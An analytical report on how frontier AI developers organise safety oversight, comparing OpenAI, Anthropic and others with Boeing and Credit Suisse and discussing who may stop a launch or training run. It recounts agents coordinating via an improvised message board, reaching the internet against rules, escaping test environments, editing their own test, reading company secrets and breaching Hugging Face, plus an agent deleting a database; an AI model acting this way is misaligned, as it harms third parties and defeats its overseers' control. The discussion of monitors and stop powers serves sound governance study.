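| Meta | None named in the framework | An unnamed leadership team takes the decisions | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | Who belongs to the leadership team |
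| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer | Works in the legal and policy department under the company's president, Brad Smith | Responsible AI Council | Which executives decide about the most capable models |
| xAI | None named; the company planned a "risk owner" for each area | Not stated | None named | Who the risk owners are and whom they report to |

None of the six frameworks covers how the safety leader is paid, assessed or removed, so outsiders can't tell how independent the leader is, even at the companies where they can identify who the leader reports to.

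Anthropic's policy assigns responsibility to one person more clearly than the others do. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to make sure the company designs the policy well and carries it out, and helps approve decisions to train or release models. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders, and Kaplan presumably has access to anyone at the company. But as chief science officer, Kaplan helps lead the research that the Responsible Scaling Officer has to judge. The arrangement gives the safety role a lot of influence but very little independence, and it works only as long as Kaplan is willing to rule against Kaplan's own projects.

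At every company, someone has authority over both research and safety and settles disputes between them. At Anthropic, one executive leads both. At OpenAI, a vice-president oversees both. At Microsoft, the person with authority over both appears to be more senior, since the responsible AI office belongs to the legal and policy side. Only serious disputes reach someone that senior, but that person also has less at stake in any one model.

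### OpenAI's reorganisations from 2024 to 2026

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team until it closed in May 2024, had long disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI said it would spread the team's work through its research groups. According to Lawfare, the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The closure alone doesn't prove that, because a company might reasonably break up a team that had lost its leaders. But OpenAI had also refused the team's requests for chips, which makes the criticism more plausible.

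OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which worked to prepare the company and the wider world for AI as capable as people, closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that the team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist and its other staff to various teams. Brundage wanted to publish with fewer constraints and complained that AI companies do not give safety enough attention by default. There was no public quarrel, and OpenAI praised the move and offered Brundage money, computing credits and early access to models. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise the independence of the new work, or appear to.

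In 2025, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stepped down as head of Preparedness, the OpenAI team that assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. He took an internship on a healthcare team at OpenAI to get back to hands-on work. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI had put all safety governance under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff.

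In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team after 16 months, describing the change as routine reorganisation. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but much of its work was explaining and promoting the company's mission, so closing it probably removed less technical safety work than the name suggests. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

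The largest change came that same month, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for the previous two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

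Chen gave two reasons. The first was that safety staff should have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models, products and launches. The second was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, so safety work needed more coordination, as Chen told Wired in remarks quoted by Gizmodo. Both reasons are respectable and match what Kaplan and Mikes found about risks that change quickly. Critics cited by The Next Web object that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Chen and the critics can both be right, because Chen was describing how to notice problems early, while the critics were describing what happens when someone objects. Gizmodo's generous reading was that a young industry is still working out where its safety checks belong. Its less generous reading was that OpenAI was cutting checks to release products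 faster, though it acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for this.

Staff saw the warning signs of the Hugging Face breach in May and June, before the merger, so the merged structure can't be blamed for the breach. The breach also gives no reason to prefer the old structure.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July to streamline before selling shares to the public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described as the head of safety. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its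 report.

The two accounts overlap more than the word "disbanded" suggests. In both, senior staff inside existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin originally objected that no single team now has an overview. OpenAI replies that Jain does, which is a good answer if Jain has staff who can combine the findings. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can break out of a test machine, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run its own experiments. Each finding might be tolerable alone, but someone has to ask what the model could do with both abilities.

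The turnover may have done as much damage as the structure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Saxon's risk staff gained influence through personal contact and tools that colleagues came to rely on. Both take time to develop, and a head of safety who stays for a year may only have begun to make the necessary contacts.

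### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' engineers do some of its checking. Until the mid-2000s, it appointed these engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. Under the system that replaced this, Boeing chose the engineers, who still worked for Boeing managers while representing the FAA. This saved the regulator from hiring thousands of specialists and used people who knew the aircraft better than visiting inspectors could.

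Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a new piece of flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries reported signs of undue pressure on the engineers at Boeing who did checks for the FAA. The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the engineers who replied had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey covered Boeing's programmes generally, not only the MAX.

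The committee also described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Safety assessments assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Several of the engineers who represented the FAA knew about the test. They were close enough to the work to learn of the danger early, which is the main advantage of putting checkers inside the organisation they check, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the regulator.

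In February 2021 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's structure did not ensure that the engineers who represent the FAA were independent enough. Boeing had already announced in 2019 that its engineers would report up through the chief engineer instead of the business leaders of each aircraft programme, and it had set up a separate product safety organisation. It later changed the management of the engineers who represent the FAA as well, and Congress gave the FAA a say over the appointment of each one.

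An expert panel ordered by Congress examined the results and reported in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews. It concluded that Boeing's new management structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, and that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

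A panel came off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, seven weeks before that report. Factory workers had left out four bolts, so the accident is not good evidence about the reporting line of design engineers. Boeing's engineers were supposed to be loyal not only to the company but also to a regulator with the legal power to ground the aircraft. A safety specialist at an AI developer is usually accountable only to their employer, so the same pressure may be even more effective.

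### Robinson's case against the culture

David Robinson left OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and argued in *The Atlantic* that rules were not the main problem. According to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's current rules on dangerous capabilities. The argument carries some weight because people who draft rules usually think rules matter. Robinson told NPR's Simon (2026) that "culture is broken", in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

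Robinson wrote that OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, watching for problems and improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* quotes Robinson blaming the recent mistakes on "the speed and flexibility with which people operate". Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants and aviation, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) adds that Robinson considers new laws insufficient and calls for a new science of controlling dangerous agents.

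OpenAI has a serious case for its approach, which thezvi quotes at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI argues that if AI improves in a series of steps, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and society gets time to adapt. But this works only while each failure is small enough to learn from. The Hugging Face breach also involved a model that was still being tested, so OpenAI can't assume that failures will happen only after release.

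In reply to Robinson, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI had also just cancelled a model launch after the model failed its safety tests. The cancellation is evidence that the company does not always rush, and it happened with safety and research under one vice-president. A few days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. It warned that such documentation is harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

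Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿 reports online comments saying that people who resign from AI companies for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. This information would be useful, but it would not help determine whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

Robinson's distinction between culture and rules is less sharp than it sounds. The essay's remedies, such as layers of backup and slower planning, are things a company has to write down, pay for and put someone in charge of. Culture also follows from what a company rewards. If it promotes the staff who ship on time, new employees will learn to ship on time, whatever the framework requires.

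But a well-designed structure can still fail because of a company's culture. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 20 attempts. Two such safeguards that fail independently will fail together once in 400 attempts. If the same hurried team built both, and the second fails half the time that the first does, they will fail together once in 40. A company can therefore have twice as many safeguards as its rivals and gain little protection from the extra ones. This is also a reason to keep safety teams somewhat separate from research, whether or not anyone is brave enough to object, because people with a different deadline and a different manager are less likely to make the same mistake.

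Robinson left amid a dispute over how OpenAI treats its safety researchers. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that the company had parted with three of them. OpenAI said they had breached its policies by mishandling sensitive information. Achiam, the former chief futurist, said that researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it mattered a great deal what the information was. Outsiders can't judge the decision without knowing that. The remaining staff may not know either, and some will be more careful about what they share.

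### Bengio's advice to leave

A few days later Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Robinson in an open letter in the newsletter *Transformer*, headlined "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (Bengio, 2026). The letter addresses researchers whom Bengio trained and those who trained on Bengio's work. Bengio admits to having played down colleagues' warnings for years and blames motivated reasoning, the tendency of people to believe what lets them continue work they love.

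Safety staff who spend every day with a research team, share in its successes and perhaps own company stock may stop seeing problems that an outsider would see. If so, the case for putting them inside research is weaker. Giving them a manager outside research can protect them from retaliation by the head of research, but not from their own wish to believe that the project is safe.

Joe Benton had made a similar move in August, from Anthropic's safety team towards METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach partly through luck. On this view, improving one company's internal structure can have only a limited effect.

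Brundage had given nearly the opposite advice when leaving OpenAI in 2024, writing that people should still go to work there, provided they take seriously that what they do and say shapes the company's culture. The economist Albert Hirschman described the underlying problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in 1970. The people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, and those who remain complain less.

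Suppose that 200 of a developer's 1,000 researchers put safety first, and 150 of them take Bengio's advice and leave. The company loses 15% of its researchers and 75% of the people most likely to object. It can probably replace them within a year, but the new hires will have applied knowing why their predecessors left. The departures would do more good if many people left several companies at once, if the companies could not easily replace them, or if those who left then tested the models from outside.

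How much a company loses when objectors leave depends on whether anyone was listening to them. If nobody was, their departure does little harm to safety and might at least alert the public. If they had found the fault that stopped a launch, losing them could do a great deal of harm. OpenAI's cancelled launch suggests that at least some insiders could still make a difference in autumn 2026, but a particular researcher can hardly decide what to do from a single case. A company that wants its safety-minded staff to stay has to give them evidence that objecting works.

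### Specialists inside research, with their pay set outside it

A company could try to get both early knowledge and honest objections by placing safety specialists in research teams but giving a head of safety outside research control over their careers. The specialists would sit with the researchers, attend their meetings and read their logs. The head of safety would hire them, assess them, set their pay and decide on their promotion. JP Morgan's private bank had a similar arrangement, in which embedded risk managers reported both to the business and to an independent risk department.

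The invented numbers from earlier give a rough idea of when this would help.

| Arrangement | Noticed in time | Reported | Acted on | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside research | 80% | 40% | 60% | 19% |
| Separate team | 40% | 90% | 30% | 11% |
| Mixed design, working well | 70% | 80% | 50% | 28% |
| Mixed design, researchers exclude the specialists | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| Mixed design, specialists go native | 70% | 40% | 50% | 14% |

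The mixed design prevents the most harm when it works well, although it is not the best on any single measure. It does worse than leaving the specialists in research when it works badly. If the figures for noticing and acting stay at 70% and 50%, the specialists have to report at least 55% of what they notice for the mixed design to come out ahead. Nobody has measured these rates at an AI company, and they affect one another. For example, researchers who expect every remark to reach the head of safety may say less around the specialists, who would then notice less.

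The evidence from Boeing supports the emphasis on pay. Even after the company changed who managed the engineers, retaliation remained possible because managers could still affect salaries and lay-off rankings. A developer would have to move all such decisions out of research, including bonuses, share grants and which posts to cut. It would also have to deal with the kind of favours Landier and colleagues describe, since the better-paid and more admired jobs at an AI company are often in research. Making specialists wait a year before joining a team they have assessed would reduce the temptation, but it would also make the safety job less attractive to ambitious people.

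The head of safety would also need a way to evaluate specialists who work in research teams. The research lead knows whether a specialist understands the model and attends meetings, so the head should ask for the lead's comments. But the lead should not be able to set the rating, or the annual review would make the specialist dependent on the lead again. The number of problems a specialist reports is a poor measure, since it rewards trivial complaints. It would be better to review a sample of decisions six months later, including those where the specialist raised no objection.

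A specialist who helps fix a model should not certify the repair, so the head of safety also needs some testers who work outside the research teams and repeat the most important checks. These testers will know less about any one model than the embedded specialists do, but they did not help build it.

OpenAI's present arrangement partly resembles the mixed design. Its specialists in cybersecurity and other dangers sit in existing teams and report to Jain. Jain reports to Glaese, who also runs research, and Glaese apparently reports to Chen. Jain may protect a specialist from an impatient research manager, but still answers to someone responsible for research progress. To adopt the full design, OpenAI would have to let someone outside research assess Jain and set Jain's pay, while leaving the specialists in their current teams.

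A stricter version uses people the company does not employ. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce work on its premises. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes. The assessors' own employers set their salaries, but OpenAI can decide not to invite them back. As visitors, they are also less likely than an employee embedded in the research team to be present when the agent first edits its test.

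## Who can stop a launch, a training run or an agent

A safety specialist who sees an agent edit its own test can tell the people running the training. Whether the run stops depends on who has the authority to interrupt it and whether that person hears in time. There are four separate powers to stop, though companies often speak of only one, and the same person rarely holds all four.

Advising means giving an opinion that the decision-maker must hear but may ignore. Delaying means postponing a decision for a limited time, usually until someone finishes a test. Vetoing means refusing a launch or a training run, which then can't go ahead unless someone more senior overrules the refusal. Stopping means halting something already running. Different people may hold these powers. For example, an executive who can veto a launch may have to rely on an on-call engineer to end an experiment overnight,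 even if that engineer had no say in whether it started.

A company has to decide who may use each power, on what evidence and how quickly, and who may overrule them. The table gives one workable set of answers for a hypothetical developer.

| Power | Who may use it | Evidence needed | How fast | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Any safety specialist | A reasoned concern | Before the decision | The decision-maker, who records why |
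| Delay | The officer for model behaviour | An open question that a test could settle | Within a day, with an expiry date | The chief executive, in writing |
| Veto | The same officer | Test results outside limits the company agreed beforehand | At each planned decision | The board |
| Stop | Whoever is on call | A serious alert that nobody can explain | Within minutes | Nobody until the run has stopped |

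The result also depends on what happens when nobody acts. Suppose the officer has time to read only half of the launch files. The other launches will wait if each one needs the officer's signature, but they will go ahead without review if a launch can proceed unless the officer objects by Friday.

People with the power to stop a system can prevent harm only if it develops slowly enough for them to act. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, so only narrower permissions or an automatic block could have prevented this. The failures at Credit Suisse and OpenAI developed over weeks or months, which left people plenty of time to step in.

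### Credit Suisse and the limits nobody enforced

The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion after its client Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang, defaulted in March 2021. The bank's directors hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) draws on more than 80 interviews.

Archegos used swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it did not own. The bank required a deposit, called margin, to protect itself if Archegos could not pay. In 2019 the bank agreed to cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. Archegos then did much more of its trading through the bank.

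The credit risk department, which was independent of the traders, set two limits for Archegos. One was a $20 million limit on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank would lose in a default, leaving aside the worst 5% of cases. By August 2020, potential exposure was almost $530 million. The other was a $250 million limit on the loss in a simulated market crash. The simulated loss reached $828 million on 22 July 2020, and Archegos exceeded this limit almost every week from then until it defaulted.

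Many people at the bank knew about the problem with Archegos. The credit analyst who covered Archegos complained that the traders' own risk team had lost the people who would push back, and that a salesperson still learning the job now ran it. That salesperson had managed the Archegos account for years. The two heads of the division received weekly reports on Archegos, but neither thought they were responsible for the American swaps business. A committee led by the investment bank's chief risk officer and chief operating officer discussed Archegos in September 2020 and again on 8 March 2021. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of the problem on 24 March, two days before the bank declared Archegos in default.

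The bank could demand more margin at three days' notice and end the swaps on any day, but its business side was afraid of losing the client. When the credit risk staff suggested asking for another $1 billion, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million.

The staff also had reasons to discount the warnings. The bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure in January 2020, and both risk teams had come to distrust the results. For the crash limit, they replaced the severe crash simulation with a milder "Bad Week" one, which Archegos also failed. In January 2021 the credit department lowered Archegos's rating, and the bank then raised the client's potential exposure limit to $50 million and its crash limit to $500 million. The bank's guidance set a maximum potential exposure of $10 million for a client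 with the new rating.

The committee set no deadline in September. In March it decided to move Archegos to margin that rises with risk, and to ask for $250 million if the move made no progress within about a week. A software team had already calculated that the bank's existing rules for such margin would require another $3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that the head of the traders' risk team had passed this figure to the credit department. Under the committee's rules, a case went higher only if the members disagreed. They agreed, so the committee became what the investigators called "the end of the escalation process". The bank never collected the $250 million, and between 11 and 19 March, as the client's shares rose, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion with the approval of both risk teams.

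On 12 March a risk analyst told a trader to hold off renewing more than $13 billion of swaps. An administrator had already started the renewal, and another trader, who had not seen the message, confirmed it. The investigators concluded that this mistake did not change the outcome, but it shows that an instruction to stop has to reach the person carrying out the action.

Acting earlier was also risky, since the credit analyst worried that Archegos might have to sell its shares in a hurry if several banks raised their margin requirements together. Archegos had also probably deceived the bank about the size of its positions, and the investigators were judging with hindsight. Still, they concluded that the bank's control systems had identified the danger. The credit department had the independence that reformers want for risk officers, but it repeatedly accepted the business side's reasons for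 waiting.

Afterwards the bank began work on a rule that would send large breaches of the exposure limit to its executive board, and then to the board's risk committee, if nobody fixed them within five days. Managers could still overrule the risk staff, but the bank now required staff to tell the committee's chair whenever the business side appealed against a risk decision to a more senior risk manager.

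### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face breach

At Credit Suisse, people with clear powers chose not to use them. It was less clear who had the power to stop a test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and the people who decided did not have all the facts. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
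| 27 June | A security alert, which led to the message board and a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym | On-call response staff | They advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | A software service failed, and responders found signs of an intrusion | Incident responders and their leaders | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the weakness they had found |
| 7 July | None | – | Hacking tests resumed |
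| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | Everyone | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A new security alert about the same service | Security responders | They began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Stolen login details at OpenAI matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Responders at both companies | OpenAI recognised its own role, and told the public on 21 July |

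The team that noticed the agents in May could have passed on a warning, even if it had no authority to stop a training run. The on-call staff had a better chance to intervene on 27 June, because they had already connected the alert to the message board and the test was still running. It is unclear from the word "advised" whether the decision was theirs. The agents continued for another week, until the service failed.

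The leaders of the July response could have waited longer before restarting the hacking tests. They had fixed the weakness they knew about, which would have been a sensible reason to restart after an ordinary fault. They did not know that the agents had been working together, so they had no particular reason to expect the agents to look for another way out. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

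The June judgement is easier to understand because a test of hacking ability produces alerts that look like hacking even when everything is going to plan. OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning might have shown whether the tests were going to plan, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It accepts, with hindsight, that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

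Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from OpenAI. Three outside researchers produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and they spent a total of six days at the company. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events between 7 and 13 July. That period starts after the missed signals of May and June.

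Stopping was also slow after OpenAI had decided to do it. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began ending the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with that model family by 23 July, then finding one more version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. A company can give someone the authority to stop a model and still lack an up-to-date list of where the model is running.

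### What OpenAI changed

In August OpenAI described a new procedure, still partly in development, for handling misbehaving models. Severity levels would define which behaviours staff must escalate and how the company responds to each. The plan would specify which security, safety and other teams must take part, and who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. For training runs, separate thresholds would determine whether staff contain a problem immediately, correct it during the run or fix it before the next one.

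Some of OpenAI's changes already included deadlines. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are allowed to end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour if both steps took the full 30 minutes. OpenAI was also building tools to end a test automatically when nobody answers a page.

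The important change is that under the new rule, responders need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June they asked whether they were required to stop the test. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 and a real incident, if left to run, costs $10 million. Pausing is then cheaper on average if the chance of a real incident is above 0.5%. A responder who paused only when an incident seemed more likely than not would let a test continue at a 40% chance of one, accepting an average loss of $4 million to save $50,000.

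The rule also protects the responder, because an engineer who interrupts an expensive run over a false alarm has done what the company asked and doesn't have to defend a personal judgement to the research lead. If the rule had covered the alert of 19 July and led responders to the right test, they would have paused that test by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets.

If the research teams can decide how serious an alert is, they can avoid the 30-minute rule by lowering its severity, much as Credit Suisse's staff avoided a limit by choosing a milder simulation. The 30 minutes also start only when the monitors page someone, so a person who notices something odd, as the team did in May, still depends on colleagues to pass the message on.

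### Approving a restart

Deciding when to resume can be harder than deciding to stop. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reported that it had suspended internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model got round the limits of its test environment. It had restored access weeks later with new monitoring. To check the monitoring, staff replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions it missed to be minor.

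The post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* objects that the company had no properly formalised standard for this decision. The objection is fair, although the replay did provide some evidence. But it tested the monitoring against misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about, and in July the agents had found a new route after responders closed the old one.

A larger pause followed when OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The pause, which OpenAI announced in August, was the first time it had halted development over safety, according to Fortune. The company had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its rules. Constantin reported that Mia Glaese, who oversees research and safety, said OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI restarted its largest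 planned training run on 28 August.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, complains that the company was improvising its safeguards. OpenAI's rules required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It had promised to write them before any model got that far, but it had not updated the rules when one did. The pause shows that the rule had some force. But because no standard had been written beforehand, the executives who wanted to resume the run could also decide which safeguards were enough.

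### Who decides on a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on every launch to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee that OpenAI created under the framework's first version in December 2023, advises the decision-maker.

Before a launch, the group receives a report of the model's test results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. If it has, the group reviews the planned safeguards and estimates the risk that would remain. Its recommendation can range from approving the launch to asking for further tests or stronger protection, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The chief executive can accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by withholding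 its opinion. The board's safety committee can reverse a decision, and has twice formally asked for a delay.

The Safety Advisory Group can therefore advise but has none of the other three powers. This has the advantage that one person answers for each launch, and a committee can't delay it by failing to agree. OpenAI also promises to document the group's recommendation and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, so there is a record if the chief executive ignores the advice. But the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members for a year at a time and chooses who leads them, so a member who often objects may not be reappointed.

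The instruction to halt development at the Critical level is the nearest thing to an automatic stop, but somebody still has to judge when a model has reached that level. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes an expert who thought that, on a plain reading of the definition, the models behind the Hugging Face breach had reached it. But one part of the definition requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", so people could disagree about whether the models met it. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether they had. A vaguer threshold leaves more of the decision to stop to the person who already has to approve the next launch.

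OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, mainly to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, the company explains in writing why a model's risks are acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where appropriate, outside experts.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
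|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own policy on the most severe risks | Compliance with particular laws |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are enough, then makes a recommendation | Makes recommendations that inform a written justification |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers them if they are a big step up in ability or reach the Critical level | Covers them in some cases, for the risk that they escape oversight |

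Not For Private Gain regards the second framework as a watered-down version of the first, partly because it does not make the group responsible for those judgements. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, so the group's daily work may not have changed. The difference could matter in a dispute, because OpenAI can be penalised under Californian law for breaking the second framework, while the policy that describes the group's role more fully is one OpenAI wrote for itself. The company was rewriting that policy in August 2026, after reorganising its safety teams in July.

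Under Anthropic's framework of December 2025, the chief executive shared the main decisions with Jared Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both had to agree, Kaplan could veto a decision, which nobody on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can do. Google DeepMind's framework of the same month relied on councils. A research head there may have to persuade several people before a launch, but if the launch went badly, it would be harder to say which of them should be held responsible.

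### What a power to stop costs

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even accurate monitors mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a developer monitors 100,000 runs a month, of which ten are dangerous. The monitors flag nine of the ten, along with one in every thousand harmless runs, or about 100, so more than nine in ten alerts are false. If responders can clear 80 of the false alerts within half an hour and they pause the rest of the flagged runs, they pause 20 harmless runs and nine dangerous ones. At $50,000 a pause, pausing the 20 harmless runs costs $1 million a month, which is cheap if each of the nine dangerous runs would have caused $10 million of damage.

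The greater harm from false alarms is that people take later alerts less seriously. Someone who has cleared a hundred harmless alerts expects the next to be harmless too. Distrust had a similar effect at Credit Suisse, where staff discounted breaches of the exposure limit after the bank changed its method of calculation. Better monitors and rotating the people on call would help. Raising the alert threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it can hide a real problem, so someone outside the research teams should approve the change.

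Delays cost more than pauses. OpenAI said its security work after the breach came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". If a company expects a model to earn $1 billion a year, a two-week delay loses it roughly $38 million in sales. The delay would be worth that cost if it cut the chance of a loss the size of Credit Suisse's by 0.7 percentage points. A company that counts only its own losses will delay too rarely, because part of the harm falls on other people.

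Competition adds to the pressure. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It has to say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. An officer who delays a launch under this pressure needs to set a date when the delay expires and name a test that would settle whether the launch can go ahead. Otherwise the delay can become a veto that nobody has to defend, and the chief executive will have good reason to take away the officer's power to delay launches.

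A power can also lapse because nobody uses it. Credit Suisse had negotiated the right to raise Archegos's margin, but each month without a demand made the next demand look more hostile to the client. At an AI developer, turnover has a similar effect. If serious emergencies happen at random about once every two years, and an engineer spends one year on call, about six in ten will finish the year without facing one.

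Drills can give staff practice in using their power to stop a launch, a training run or an agent. OpenAI's 2023 framework put its Preparedness team in charge of safety drills, but the 2025 version gave drills lower priority than continuous attacks on the company's safeguards by its own testers. Those attacks show whether the safeguards work, but not whether the engineer on call knows how to end a run or whether a research lead will try to talk the engineer out of it. A drill could test both by having on-call staff pause a real but expendable training run without warning the research team, and timing how long the run took to stop.

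## Board committees, internal audit and outside reviewers

A developer's managers organise its safety drills and decide what the directors hear about them. If a research lead talks an engineer out of stopping a run during a drill, the board may learn only that the drill took place. Board committees, internal auditors and outside reviewers can check on management only if they can get information that management has not chosen to give them.

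A reassuring summary from management can be weak evidence that a launch is safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose one planned launch in ten has a serious hidden problem, and management's summary mentions the problem in 30% of those cases. When the summary mentions no problem, the chance of one falls only from 10% to about 7%. Having a second committee read the same summary leaves the chance at 7%. Now suppose the first committee also questions safety staff in private, and they reveal 60% of the problems the summary left out. If the staff also report no problem, the chance falls to about 3%.

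The safety staff may not know everything, so a committee also needs its own access to test results and incident records, and someone to read them. It needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. HBOS's directors lacked that expertise in banking. It needs time, since a director who gives the company two days a month can't study a training run. It needs the power to delay a launch, because otherwise executives can go ahead despite its concerns.

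### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the company that builds OpenAI's models. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the company's safety practices and can require changes, up to halting a model's release. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for a list of commitments. The most important of these, according to Not For Private Gain, is that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security.

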